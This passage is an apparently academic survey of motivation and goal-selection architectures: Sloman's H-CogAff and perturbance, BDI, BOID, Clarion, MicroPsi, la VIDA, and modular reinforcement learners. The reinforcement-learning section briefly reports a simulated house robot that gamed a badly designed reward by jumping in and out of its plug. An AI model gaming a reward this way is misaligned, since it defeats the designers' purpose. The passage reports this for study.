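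In H-CogAff, all components can run at once and send information in any direction. The edge of the ditch can trigger an alarm while the planner is still working out what the baby is doing. The planner's new goal can direct the cameras towards the ditch, which changes what perception supplies next. Sloman describes Brooks's subsumption architecture as another variant, with several pipelines running side by side in the reactive row.

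Sloman says of the three layers and the alarms in H-CogAff that "none is in total control", meaning that none is guaranteed to override the others in every conflict. An alarm can interrupt the planner, and meta-management can raise the threshold for later interruptions, but a sufficiently intense signal may still pass it.

The claim is compatible with a good deal of central control. The nursemaid's planner assesses all the motives that get through the filter and issues nearly all the commands, so it could reasonably be called a top-level controller when nothing urgent is happening. It differs from an Omega design when something urgent happens, because the planner then loses control over what it processes. The many active components also conflict with one another, and Sloman infers that such a mind needs arbitration mechanisms, such as the attention filter.

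Sloman warns that architectures with similar diagrams often differ greatly once someone specifies which way information flows and which parts run concurrently. H-CogAff is itself partly underspecified. The filter does well on the test for inner controllers, since anybody could build a device that compares two numbers. Meta-management does less well because, although it does less than the whole agent, "evaluating" the agent's thinking covers several difficult abilities that nobody has fully specified.

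### Who monitors the monitor

In 1996 Sloman let the third layer monitor itself, which avoided a regress in which every monitor needs another above it. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) adds that controllers could in principle be stacked without end, but that practical limits will keep the stack short.

He also describes a working system in which the series forms a loop. The software, from Catriona Kennedy's doctoral research, protects a computer from intruders. After training, each of its several monitors can detect unusual behaviour in the main system, the other monitors and itself, and can repair a damaged module by restoring its original code. To stay hidden, an intruder has to disable every monitor at the same time. Sloman doesn't claim that anything in nature works this way.

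Kennedy's system shows that mutual monitoring can replace a final monitor. It explains less about where an agent's standards come from, because her monitors learn what counts as normal during training and repair restores the original code. People who reconsider their ideals don't return to an earlier version of themselves. H-CogAff's main resources for explaining that kind of revision are the influence of culture and the ability to compare one's own strategies with their results.

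### Losing control of attention

A mind can fail to filter its motives. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) call a partial or total loss of control of attention "perturbance", and their main example is grief.

Suppose a woman whose brother has died is trying to write a report at work. Her meta-management layer has raised the threshold to 0.8 (the numbers are again illustrative) so that she can concentrate. A song on the radio triggers the motive to phone him, with an insistence of 0.9. Her planner considers the motive and rejects it because nothing can satisfy it. But the rejection doesn't change the motive's generator, so the next reminder produces the same motive. She notices this and wants it to stop, but her attention keeps returning to him.

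Frankfurt described an unwilling addict whose second-order volition fails to affect what he does, but he didn't give a mechanism. H-CogAff offers a possible one, in which a higher layer can evaluate a motive negatively without being able to turn off its generator. The design can also account for the smoker in Ainslie's theory who looks away from the cigarettes, since meta-management includes directing attention. Looking away prevents the generator from firing, which may be easier than blocking a strong motive once it exists.

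Sloman classes these states as tertiary emotions. Primary emotions, such as being startled, come from the reactive layer and its alarms. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension about a risky plan, require the ability to imagine what might happen. Tertiary emotions, which include infatuation, humiliation and grief, involve losing control of one's thoughts, and he points out that only someone who has had that control can lose it. A newborn baby may therefore be unable to grieve in this sense, however distressed it looks. Sloman admits that the classification is somewhat superficial because it ignores how emotions develop over time. For example, a flash of anger is very different from jealousy that gradually comes to affect someone's whole life.

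Grief can also lie dormant for months and still return easily. *Mental Perturbance* allows for this by defining perturbance as a tendency: motivators tend to disrupt a person's executive processes, and would do so even if the person tried to prevent it. Someone who makes no effort to stop thinking about a new lover can therefore be in this state without ever having felt a loss of control. The definition may be too broad, though, because it also seems to cover a good ditch alarm, which is supposed to interrupt the minder even when the minder is trying to concentrate on something else.

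The philosopher Dan Lloyd gives a happier example in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, his response to the 1996 paper. He recalls puzzling over what to write while his one-year-old daughter opened and closed a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper.

Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in their *Commentary* on the same paper, criticise its ideas of perturbance and self-control. They also object that it reduces the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglects other functions that grief may have in a person's emotions and motives. This seems a fair objection if the paper is meant as a complete theory of grief, since explaining why a thought keeps coming back doesn't explain why losing a brother hurts, or whether a mourner would want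 the thoughts to stop. The objection has less force against the narrower claim that a mind with limited attention and crude filters will sometimes lose control of what it thinks about.

### Motives that serve no reward

The theory so far explains what happens to a motive after a generator has produced it. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), Sloman turned to the generators. He argued that some motives come from internal reflexes, contrary to the common assumption that an agent wants something only because it expects a reward, such as pleasure or relief from pain. An internal reflex is triggered, much as a tap below the knee triggers a kick, but it produces a desire instead of a movement.

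A very simple design is enough to make the idea clear:

1. A perceptual system detects events and stores descriptions of them.
2. A reflex copies some of these descriptions into a store of desires. It doesn't evaluate them first.
3. A planner takes a description from the store and looks for a way to make it true.

Suppose a robot built like this sees a block fall off a table. The reflex adds "a block falls off the table" to its desires, and the robot pushes another block over the edge. It hasn't predicted a reward or compared this outcome with a better one. It may learn something about blocks and edges that could be useful later, but it doesn't push the block in order to learn.

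Sloman called this kind of motivation architecture-based, because the agent has the motive as a result of how it is built. He thought evolution could favour such reflexes if they led young animals to pick up knowledge that later helped them survive. The animals would not need to know of the benefit. This would fit much of children's play, although adults could have such motives too.

A defender of reward can reply that reward still explains the block-pushing, but that it acted earlier, during evolution. If evolution kept the copying reflex because animals that had it left more offspring, then reproductive success is the reward that shaped the reflex, and the block-pushing serves that reward.

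The reply is right about how the reflex might have arisen, but it uses "reward" in a different sense. Reproductive success happens to a population over many generations. It is not a signal that the robot or the child receives, predicts or tries to increase. A child who pushes a block off a table is not trying to have more descendants. An engineer could also build the copying reflex into the robot directly, with no history of selection, and the robot would generate the same desires.

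The reply is much stronger when the shaping happens within an agent's lifetime. Suppose a robot's reflex at first copied every event, and a reward signal then strengthened the copying of some events and weakened it for others. The robot would still not calculate a reward each time it formed a desire, but its rewards would explain which desires it forms. An experimenter could test this by removing the reward. If the desires faded, they would have depended on the reward, and if they persisted unchanged for years, Sloman's account would look more plausible.

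The question would be difficult to settle by watching people. Sloman argues that infinitely many architectures could produce any given set of behaviours. A reward theorist can always suggest that children enjoy the bang when the block lands, and a supporter of Sloman can answer that the enjoyment came after the desire. The simple design shows that motives without rewards are possible, which refutes the claim that all motivation must be based on reward. How many human motives arise without rewards is an open empirical question.

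A motive that began without a reward still has to compete with other motives. If the block-pushing robot also has a low battery, the mechanism that chooses between its two desires might well compare their expected rewards. A mind could therefore be architecture-based in how it generates motives and reward-based in how it selects among them. Ainslie's theory allows the reward-based selection but not motives without reward, since it holds that every competing urge carries some reward.

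### Whether emotion needs a component of its own

In Sloman's theory, emotions come from the interaction of mechanisms that have other purposes, such as alarms, filters and planners, and there is no emotion module. He calls a model of emotion shallow if it consists of little more than a variable named "fear" and some rules that depend on its value. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) of IBM praise his layered design but argue that it is incomplete, and may prove unworkable, unless emotion has an active and central part in guiding thought.

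Part of the dispute concerns the neurologist Antonio Damasio's conclusion that intelligence requires emotion. He based it on patients with frontal lobe damage who had lost both certain emotions and the ability to manage their lives. Sloman thinks this is a fallacy, since the damage may have disabled a mechanism for controlling attention that both depend on. He compares it with an operating system that runs many programs at once. When it has too little memory, it can start "thrashing", which means spending more time moving data around than doing useful work. Damage that limited the computer to one program at a time would end both the thrashing and the benefits of running several programs, but that wouldn't show that thrashing helps the computer run them.

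The comparison shows that Damasio's inference isn't valid, but his conclusion could still be true. Alvarado and colleagues offer other evidence for it. Experimenters have changed people's moods and found effects on memory, perception and attention. Positive moods can help people solve problems, which alarms and conflicts over limited resources don't explain well. Alvarado and colleagues also argue that with a general emotional mechanism, designers wouldn't have to anticipate every conflict between processes and write a separate response to each.

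They go too far in describing Sloman's conception of emotion as a by-product with no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. Perturbance emerges from other mechanisms, but it still changes what a person thinks about and does, just as thrashing is a by-product that can bring a computer to a halt.

Their own mechanism relies on arousal and valence. Arousal determines how strongly an emotion affects the rest of the mind, and high arousal narrows attention. Valence marks a state or experience as good or bad for the agent's goals. Both influence control at four levels: the body, responses to the environment, attention, and conscious reflection. Arousal has much the same effect as a rising filter threshold, so the two designs are closer here than the argument over the word "emotion" suggests.

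They differ more over valence. A signal of good and bad that reaches every level is close to the common currency that Beaudoin and Sloman doubt a person can have. The evidence about mood favours some signal with widespread effects, but it doesn't show that the signal could be used to rank a friendship against a person's health.

Alvarado and colleagues planned to use emotion and motivation throughout Joshua Blue, a program that would learn from experience in a rich environment. Ideas would become more or less active as "interest" spread through a network, and different processes would operate at different levels of activity. The researchers expected common sense and an understanding of language to emerge from this. In 2002 Joshua Blue was still a design, so it was not yet evidence that an emotional component works better than Sloman's alternative.

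### What the Birmingham group built

Sloman's side also has limited evidence from working programs. When Beaudoin and Sloman described the nursemaid in 1991, Beaudoin was still writing the program. Ian Wright and Sloman's 1997 report on MINDER1 describes a partially implemented simulated agent in which, they say, perturbance emerged from the interaction of subsystems. This supports the claim that perturbance needs no module of its own, but it is not evidence that human grief has the same cause, since Wright and Sloman chose both the subsystems and the meaning of "perturbance".

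From about 1994 the group also used SimAgent, a toolkit for building agents whose components run concurrently. Its rules can check the contents of one memory and change the contents of another, so one part of an agent can monitor and modify a different part. The rules are stored in memories that the program can edit, so in principle an agent could extend its own architecture. According to Sloman, only Kennedy had experimented with this by 2008.

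In 2001 Sloman wrote that the field was a long way from building a system with everything in H-CogAff. He also thought that the AI systems of the time did not really want anything or care whether they succeeded, even if programmers could make them look as though they did, because wanting and caring seem to require kinds of architecture that nobody had yet analysed. This limits H-CogAff as a theory of motivation, since it was more a sketch of where wanting would fit in a mind than an account of what wanting is.

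Beaudoin has continued to develop the theory, most recently in essays published in 2026 under the name luccogzest. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* applies it to the debate about whether AI systems are intelligent. He asks readers to imagine two systems that do equally well on a planning task. One represents alternative futures, weighs them against several concerns and revises its plan when circumstances change. The other has learned statistical regularities that produce equally good answers without these mechanisms. Beaudoin argues that we can't distinguish between them by a test score and should ask what architecture each has. He counts architecture-based motivation and meta-management among the properties that matter.

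This is a reasonable warning against inferring motives from performance, but it creates a difficulty for Sloman's own position. Researchers can inspect at least part of a program's architecture, but they have to infer a person's largely from behaviour and studies of the brain, and Sloman thinks neither is enough to determine it.

In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin extends the concept to art. He suggests that music and poetry use repetition because it resembles the way a perturbing thought returns, letting an audience experience perturbance in a controlled, enjoyable form. He doesn't claim the concept has the rigour or maturity of Newton's laws of motion. In a set of slides on the same subject, Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka list several unsolved problems, including how motivators develop and how the mind manages insistence. Until someone can say what determines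 a motive's insistence, the theory can describe a mourner's loss of control but can't predict which reminders will cause it or when they will lose their effect.

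## Goal selection in belief–desire–intention agents and in Clarion

In Beaudoin and Sloman's nursery, several motives can pass the attention filter at once, and the planner has no general rule for choosing among them. Other designers have supplied such a rule in agents that pass candidate goals to a single process, which selects the ones to pursue. This process is often simple, so the harder questions are where the candidates come from and who set the priorities that decide between them.

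### The belief–desire–intention loop

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that people have too little time to keep reconsidering everything, so they form intentions, which commit them to a course of action and narrow what they need to think about next. Programmers turned this idea into the belief–desire–intention (BDI) architecture. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are states it would like to bring about, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. Desires can conflict, but intentions should be compatible. *Generalised BDI Planning* (2025) identifies the main insight as separating reasoning about what is true from reasoning about what to do.

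Suppose the robot minder is carrying a hungry baby to the kitchen. A BDI program would repeat the following loop:

1. **Update beliefs.** The sensors report that the battery is at 20 per cent and that there are toys all over the floor.
2. **Generate options.** Given its beliefs and desires, the minder could recharge or tidy up.
3. **Filter the options against existing intentions.** The minder needs both arms to carry the baby, so it discards tidying. Recharging is compatible with the feed, because there is a charger in the kitchen.
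4. **Adopt.** The minder chooses among the remaining options and adds recharging to its intentions.
5. **Act.** It carries out the next step of an intention, drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil, and returns to step 1.

Beaudoin and Sloman's filter admits motives that are insistent enough to deserve attention. The filter in a belief–desire–intention agent instead admits options that fit with what the agent is already doing. If the agent is carrying one baby to the kitchen and another is in the ditch, rescuing the second doesn't fit with the current task, so the designer has to add an override for emergencies.

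Desires enter at step 2. In many BDI programs they are little more than triggers in a library of plans. A programmer might write "when the battery falls below 25 per cent and the charger is free, go to the charger". With that line, the programmer decides what makes the minder want to recharge, when it does so and how. The programmer also writes the rule for the choice at step 4.

An agent could choose between goals partly by how much of each it has already achieved. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Quantifying the Completeness of BDI Goals*, sketch a way to measure this when intentions conflict. The minder could then favour a nearly finished feed over a barely begun tidy-up. This avoids wasted effort, but it would be a bad rule on its own because it would also favour the feed over a rescue that had only just started.

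A program can also leave some of these judgments to a language model. In *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of how public opinion develops on social media, the designers list candidate motivations for each type of user. A language model selects from the list according to the user's beliefs and rates the intensity of each motivation on a five-level scale. The designers use a model because the same news may arouse one person's sense of justice and another's curiosity, which fixed rules would struggle to capture. However, nobody has specified how the model decides. It does worse than a plan library on the test for inner controllers, even if its choices look more human.

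### Where an autonomous agent gets its goals

It is not obvious that a BDI agent has goals of its own if the programmer has settled so much. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) treat having one's own goals as what makes an agent autonomous. They call anything that serves a purpose an agent, including a cup while it holds someone's coffee, but the cup's goal comes from the coffee drinker. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to adopt goals. Greed, for example, might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Greed doesn't specify anything to be done, so it works as a motive generator, and the goal it produces is the motive.

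Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous agent is a robot that fits tyres to cars. Its motivations are achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement normally leads it to fit tyres, but when its power runs low, hunger produces the goal of recharging. If it has worked for so long that it might overheat, self-preservation produces the goal of pausing. They count the robot as autonomous because it generates these goals itself in response to its environment.

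This seems too generous. The designer defined "achievement" as fitting tyres, and a factory owner could get much the same behaviour by ordering the robot to fit tyres and adding two safety rules. The robot has some independence, since it can change goals without a new order. But it generates its goals only in the sense that it determines when to pursue purposes someone else gave it.

Motivations also stop a regress. If every agent adopted its goals from another agent, no goal could have originated anywhere. Luck and d'Inverno's *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (1998) ends the regress with agents that have a fixed range of motivations, which we can regard as innate. This explains where goals come from by assuming the motivations, which is legitimate, just as it was legitimate to end Ryle's regress with a comparator.

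Luck and d'Inverno's agent doesn't invent goals either. From a repository of known goals, it selects the set with the greatest "motivational effect", a number that depends on the agent's motivations and current goals. Comparing sets lets the agent recognise that two goals are incompatible or that one makes another unnecessary. But a repository of 20 goals contains more than a million possible sets, and the specification defines which set the agent should select, but not how to find it or calculate its effect. The 1998 paper also describes a simpler rule in which each motivation has a strength, and either the strongest takes control or a motivation must exceed a threshold before the agent acts on it. Hunger, for instance, grows while the agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats.

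### One conflict under two orders of priority

A designer can avoid numbers by ranking the sources of goals. The BOID architecture ranks beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, whose initials give it its name. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes each source as a set of rules of the form "if A, then B, unless B contradicts something already concluded". The program starts from its observations and applies the rules in order of priority. This order represents the agent's type, such as selfish if desires rank above obligations, or social if obligations rank above desires.

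Suppose the minder has four rules:

- **Belief:** if I go to the charger, nobody will be watching the ditch.
- **Obligation:** if it is noon, feed the baby.
- **Obligation:** if nobody will be watching the ditch, call the second minder.
- **Desire:** if the battery is low, go to the charger.

It is noon, the battery is low, and the minder can't feed the baby and go to the charger at the same time. Beliefs rank highest in both orders.

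| Stage | Social: obligations before desires | Selfish: desires before obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts feeding the baby | Adopts going to the charger |
| 2 | Rejects the charger, which conflicts with feeding | Concludes that nobody will be watching the ditch |
| 3 | No other rule applies | Rejects feeding, but adopts calling the second minder |

The two minders have the same rules and information and differ only in the order of priority. The selfish minder still has obligations, and it calls for help because doing so doesn't conflict with what it wants.

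Anyone can trace why each minder acted as it did, which is a considerable advantage over an unexplained score. But a ranking ignores amounts. The selfish minder would go to the charger whether the baby had missed one meal or three, unless the designer wrote a separate rule for three missed meals and gave it a higher priority.

Ranking the four sources also can't resolve a conflict between two obligations. Pandžić and colleagues consider someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. BOID can give the rule about helping the child priority over the rule about keeping the promise, but the reason remains implicit. Their extended version therefore adds rules that start from a purpose, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break a promise, meet the friend". The agent can then justify its choice by saying that saving a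 life matters more than keeping a promise. This is an improvement, but the agent still needs a ranking of the two purposes, and Watson's critics raised the same difficulty about values.

The new rules also prevent a kind of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and has the rule "I can have decaf only if decaf is available". If the program reasons forwards from the desire using this rule, it concludes that decaf is available. In the extended version, the agent has to check that decaf is available before it can realistically pursue the goal.

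### From drives to goals in Clarion

BDI designs borrow their vocabulary from everyday explanations of action. Ron Sun's Clarion is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of how the parts of a mind work together, and he intends it as a psychological theory. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, describes its four subsystems:

| Subsystem | What it does |
|---|---|
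| Action-centred | Selects actions, using knowledge of how to do things |
| Non-action-centred | Reasons and remembers, using knowledge of facts |
| Motivational | Produces drives and holds goals |
| Metacognitive | Regulates the other subsystems and selects goals |

Each subsystem in Clarion has two levels. The upper level uses symbols and rules for explicit, roughly conscious processes, and the lower level uses neural networks for implicit ones.

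In Clarion, a drive is a basic motive such as achievement, affiliation, power, autonomy or deference. The situation and the agent's own propensities determine how active each drive is in the motivational subsystem. The metacognitive subsystem then selects a goal that would help satisfy the active drives, and the action-centred subsystem selects an action that suits the goal and the situation. If the result satisfies the drives, the agent receives reinforcement, from which it can learn. This reward comes from the agent's own drives, whereas in the gating model of working memory it came from the experimenter.

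A weighted sum is a simple way to illustrate the selection of a goal. For each goal, multiply the strength of every drive by the degree to which the goal would satisfy it, and add the results:

strength of goal = sum over all drives of (strength of drive × degree to which the goal satisfies it)

Suppose a student has an essay to write and can either work alone or join a study group. Her achievement drive has a strength of 0.6 and her affiliation drive 0.5. Working alone would satisfy achievement to a degree of 0.9 and affiliation not at all, while the group would satisfy each to a degree of 0.6. (All these numbers are invented.)

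- Working alone: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.54
- Joining the group: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66

She joins the group. Under Luck and d'Inverno's simpler rule, the strongest drive alone would have determined her goal. Hers is achievement, so she would have worked alone. Her flatmate has the same achievement drive, but his affiliation drive is only 0.2. The group scores 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 for him, so he works alone. Sun explains personality largely through such differences in drive strength, so two people can behave differently even if they select their goals in the same way.

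Finding the numbers is harder than adding them. The student has to know a good deal about study groups, and about the people in this one, to know that it would satisfy affiliation to a degree of 0.6. The sum also assumes that achievement and affiliation can be traded off at some rate, and Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that people always have such a common scale.

Sun says Clarion has been well validated against psychological data, and models based on it have covered behaviour from performance at work to moral judgment. These models are evidence that drives help explain behaviour. They are weaker evidence for a separate subsystem that selects goals, because a different arrangement of parts might fit the same data.

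### Urges and learned goals in MicroPsi

MicroPsi, which Joscha Bach based on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of the mind, puts more emphasis on how an agent acquires its goals. Each of the agent's needs has a set-point, and an urge signals how far the current level is from it. If the minder's battery had a set-point of 80 per cent and a charge of 30 per cent, the urge to recharge would reflect a gap of 50 percentage points.

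The minder doesn't need to know at first what would reduce the gap. If it bumps into the charger while exploring and its charge rises, it learns to associate the charger with relief from that urge. The next time the battery runs low, reaching the charger can become a goal, even though no programmer listed it as one.

An agent that can discover new ways to meet a need has an advantage over one with a fixed repository, especially in an unfamiliar place. But its needs and set-points still come from the designer. If the robot's battery lasted longer when kept at 60 per cent, learning where the charger is wouldn't correct the set-point of 80 per cent.

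### La VIDA on a desert island

An agent's assigned goals may also stop applying. In *la VIDA*, Addison (2024) imagines a household robot, Alfred, that is separated from its family on a sea voyage and ends up on a deserted island. Alfred still works perfectly but has no floors to vacuum and nobody to give it instructions.

Addison gives Alfred an identity profile with roles, beliefs, drives, five personality traits and ten values. Among the values, for example, achievement is rated 1 and hedonism −1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some drives follow from roles, so being a housekeeper gives Alfred a drive to maintain order. The program ranks the available goals by how useful they are and how well they fit the profile. It draws on psychological research finding that people put more sustained effort into goals that fit their values and identity. Alfred selects goals from a library, as Luck and d'Inverno's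 agent does, and doesn't form new ones.

To test the motivation system, Addison carried out an ablation, an experiment that removes a component to find out what it contributes. She compared the program with and without the motivation system over 100 runs, measuring the average utility that Alfred accumulated from pursuing between one and seven goals. The version with motivations did better overall. However, the two versions were in different places and had different goals:

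| Goal | Utility | Home, without motivations | Island, with motivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | No | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | No | Yes |
| Maintain self | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | No | Yes |
| Replenish energy | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The island offers better goals. An agent that chose goals at random and always succeeded would average 9 units per goal at home and 11 on the island. An agent that achieved the two most useful goals in each place would get 23 units at home and 33 on the island. This difference doesn't depend on having a motivation system, so the experiment can't show how much of Alfred's improvement came from having one. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same place and the same goals.

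The profile's influence is also hard to interpret, because Addison generated the numbers that describe each goal at random and then reused them. Exploring, for instance, scores −0.99 for benevolence. A match between these scores and Alfred's values is therefore weak evidence that the goal would suit a conscientious housekeeper. Alfred's recorded well-being rose during the experiment, but the program calculates well-being partly from how well goals fit the profile, and it also uses that fit as one criterion for choosing goals.

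Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and acknowledges that the starting values could explain them. She recommends repeating the experiment with many randomly generated profiles and goal libraries. Her journal article *La VIDA* (2025) again reports that the motivated version pursued more useful goals, and its appendix lists the same two settings as the starting points for the ablation. *La VIDA* (2026) reprints the article's abstract and adds no experiment.

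### Whether the selector is a homunculus

A selector that applies BOID's priority order or adds up weighted drives is an arbitrator, like the nursery comparator. It can make the final choice of what the agent pursues without being a homunculus.

The homunculus could more easily return in the steps that prepare the choice than in the choice itself. "Generate options" is harmless if it means looking up triggers in a plan library, but it leaves a great deal unexplained if it means thinking of everything worth doing. Clarion's metacognitive subsystem raises a similar concern because, besides selecting goals, it determines when to reason, what to reason about, which kind of reasoning to use and how much effort to spend. Sun proposes a cost-benefit calculation for effort. Each of the other jobs needs a comparable mechanism, or the subsystem will have the same problem as Baddeley's central executive.

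### What can revise the drives

In these agents, the drives themselves change less than their strength and the goals chosen to satisfy them. Hunger rises and falls, for example, and an agent can learn from experience which goals satisfy it. Alfred records how often each kind of goal succeeded and how much effort and frustration it involved, and this record can influence its later choices.

Even a fixed set of drives could greatly affect what an agent learns. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, propose that two systems with identical experiences but different basic directives would organise their knowledge differently. They have not built such a system, but the idea is plausible, since a hungry animal and a frightened one could remember different things about the same wood.

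Some agent models limit changes to the drives themselves or leave them unexplained. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a household agent has seven values, including hedonism, achievement and stewardship. Fixed weights represent how much each value matters to the agent, which tries to gain as much total value as possible. The agent can use these weights to compare very different courses of action, but it does not evaluate the weights themselves. Luck and d'Inverno's 1995 paper leaves open how motivations change in response to the environment. The later version lets their strengths vary but keeps the range of motivations fixed.

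Revision is difficult for such agents because, if success means satisfying a drive, an agent with a harmful drive will seem to be doing well whenever it satisfies that drive. A greedy robot that robs a bank has evidence that bank robbery works, and its greed may subside for a while, but it has not learned that greed is a bad motivation.

Other drives could supply that criticism. Suppose a Clarion agent keeps losing friends when it tries to satisfy its drive for power. A mechanism could detect that satisfying this drive regularly frustrates the drive for affiliation, and weaken the drive for power. The agent would then be judging one of its motives from the standpoint of another, as Watson thought people do with their values. The metacognitive subsystem would be a natural place for this mechanism, since Sun makes it responsible for regulating the other subsystems, but he describes it as selecting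 goals, effort and methods of reasoning. An engineer who added the mechanism would also have to decide which drive to weaken, since the same record shows affiliation frustrating power.

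## Reinforcement learners with one module per need

Clarion's selector uses numbers for how well each goal would satisfy each drive, and someone has to supply them. A reinforcement learning agent estimates such numbers from the results of its own actions. If it has several needs, it can learn a single set of estimates for all of them, or it can have a separate learner for each need and a rule for settling conflicts between the learners. Sloman would object that neither design could explain all motivation, because some motives serve no reward, but both are specific enough to compare by experiment.

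A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, such as 10 for reaching a charger. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The action value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, and the robot minder is three moves from its charger. Moving towards the charger then has an action value of 8.1, while moving away has an action value of 6.6 because the robot would have to come back.

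Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example.

### A house robot with one reward

*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) describes eight ways for a simulated house robot to choose between its goals and tests six of them. The robot vacuums, watches strangers, keeps out of the family's way, puts out fires and returns to a plug to recharge. In the simplest design, a single learner receives one combined reward, including 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt, 0.1 for arriving at the plug and minus 1 for getting in the family's way.

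Such a sum is hard to get right. Humphrys once accidentally designed a reward that the robot could best maximize by jumping in and out of the plug non-stop. The single learner also has to learn 10.8 million action values, because the robot's senses distinguish 1.2 million situations and it has nine possible actions in each. Humphrys didn't have enough computer memory to store them all, so he used neural networks to approximate them.

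A module concerned only with dirt can leave out most of this. Its inputs are the direction of the nearest dirt and whether the vacuum bag is full, which makes 20 situations and 180 action values. Eight modules of this size need 1,440 values in total, few enough to keep in a table. But the robot has only one body, so some mechanism must choose what it does when the modules give their highest values to different actions.

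### The largest loss or the largest sum

Humphrys, in *W-learning*, took from Brooks the idea of several modules that could each control the robot alone, and made them compete. Each module puts forward its preferred action, the one with its highest Q, along with a weight W. The robot carries out the action with the largest weight. The weight represents how much the module stands to lose if another module's action goes ahead instead. A module learns it as follows:

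1. Another module wins, and the robot carries out that module's action.
2. The losing module observes the reward it gets and the situation it ends up in.
3. It works out how far this falls short of what it expected from its own preferred action, and moves W towards the difference.

The winning module does not update its own weight. Because it has lost nothing, an update would move its weight towards zero, and another module would take over. The winner would then keep changing. With the winner's weight fixed, the competition for each situation ends when no other module's losses are large enough to raise its weight above the winner's.

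*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed a different rule. Each module sends an arbitrator its Q-values for every action, and the arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. Humphrys described the same rule in 1996 as "Maximize Collective Happiness" but did not test it.

Suppose the robot minder has a Feed module and a Recharge module, and three possible actions:

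| Action | Feed | Recharge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the baby on the spot | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Go to the charger alone | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Carry the baby to the charger and feed it there | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Taking Recharge's preferred action lowers Feed's value from 10 to 2, a loss of 8, while taking Feed's preferred action lowers Recharge's value from 9 to 3, a loss of 6. Feed's loss is larger, so under W-learning the minder feeds the baby on the spot. Under Q-decomposition, it carries the baby to the charger. W-learning could never choose this combined trip here, because neither module ranks it first.

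Humphrys pointed out that the sum has its own weakness. Suppose eight modules would each lose 1 unit if the minder interrupted its chores, and a Ditch module would lose 6 if it didn't. The chores win by 8 to 6, even if there will be no later chance to get the baby out of the ditch. Under W-learning, the Ditch module wins. A supporter of the sum could reply that the fault lies in the numbers, because rescuing a baby should count for far more than six chores. This seems right, but a designer who adds modules one at a time may not notice when their combined weight becomes dangerous.

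Humphrys measured the house robot's performance in points per 100 steps:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with a strict order of priority | 8.6 |
| W-learning | 13.4 |
| Modules plus a switch that learns which one to obey | 13.6 |
| W-learning in which each module takes all the senses into account | 14.9 |
| The module with the highest Q wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

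In the negotiated version, each module can look up how much it would lose from another module's action, so it doesn't have to learn this by losing to that module. A random module starts as leader, and any module that would lose more than the leader replaces it, until no such module remains. With eight modules, this took 2.3 rounds on average.

Part of the modular designs' advantage came from extra tuning. For basic W-learning and the last three methods in the table, Humphrys searched over the sizes of the modules' rewards and reported the best result. He did not tune the switch this way, but it still scored more than twice as much as the single learner, so its result is better evidence that dividing up the problem made it easier to learn.

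### Modules that expect to be in charge

Both rules depend on accurate Q-values, which modules that share a body can easily get wrong. Q-learning's formula uses the highest Q in the next situation. This makes sense when the learner will choose the next action itself, but in a modular agent that action may suit a different module.

Suppose the minder can stay in the nursery, where a snack for the baby and a slow charger are worth 6 to Feed and 6 to Recharge. Or it can go into the hall, which leads to the kitchen and to a fast charger, but there is only time to visit one of them. The kitchen is worth 10 to Feed and nothing to Recharge, and the fast charger is worth 10 to Recharge and nothing to Feed. (The example ignores discounting.)

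With Q-learning, Feed values the hall at 10 on the assumption that the minder will go on to the kitchen, and Recharge values it at 10 on the assumption that the minder will go on to the charger. The hall's total is therefore 20, against 12 for the nursery, so the minder goes into the hall, even though it can collect only 10 from there.

A method called Sarsa corrects this by replacing the highest Q in the next situation with the Q of the action the agent actually takes there. If the minder usually goes on to the kitchen, Recharge learns a value of zero for the hall. The hall's total falls to 10, and the minder stays in the nursery.

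Russell and Zimdars found that, in general, an agent whose modules all use Sarsa reaches the policy that is best for their combined reward, whereas one whose modules use local Q-learning ends up with a worse policy. Sarsa works because all the modules estimate the results of the same behaviour. Their values add up to the value that a single learner with the summed reward would give that behaviour, so the arbitrator makes the same choice as that learner would.

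The error matters less when an agent discounts future rewards heavily. Humphrys's modules used Q-learning, but with a discount factor of 0.6, so a reward five steps away counted for only 8 per cent of its size. Overestimating rewards that far ahead could do little harm.

### Arbitration without comparable rewards

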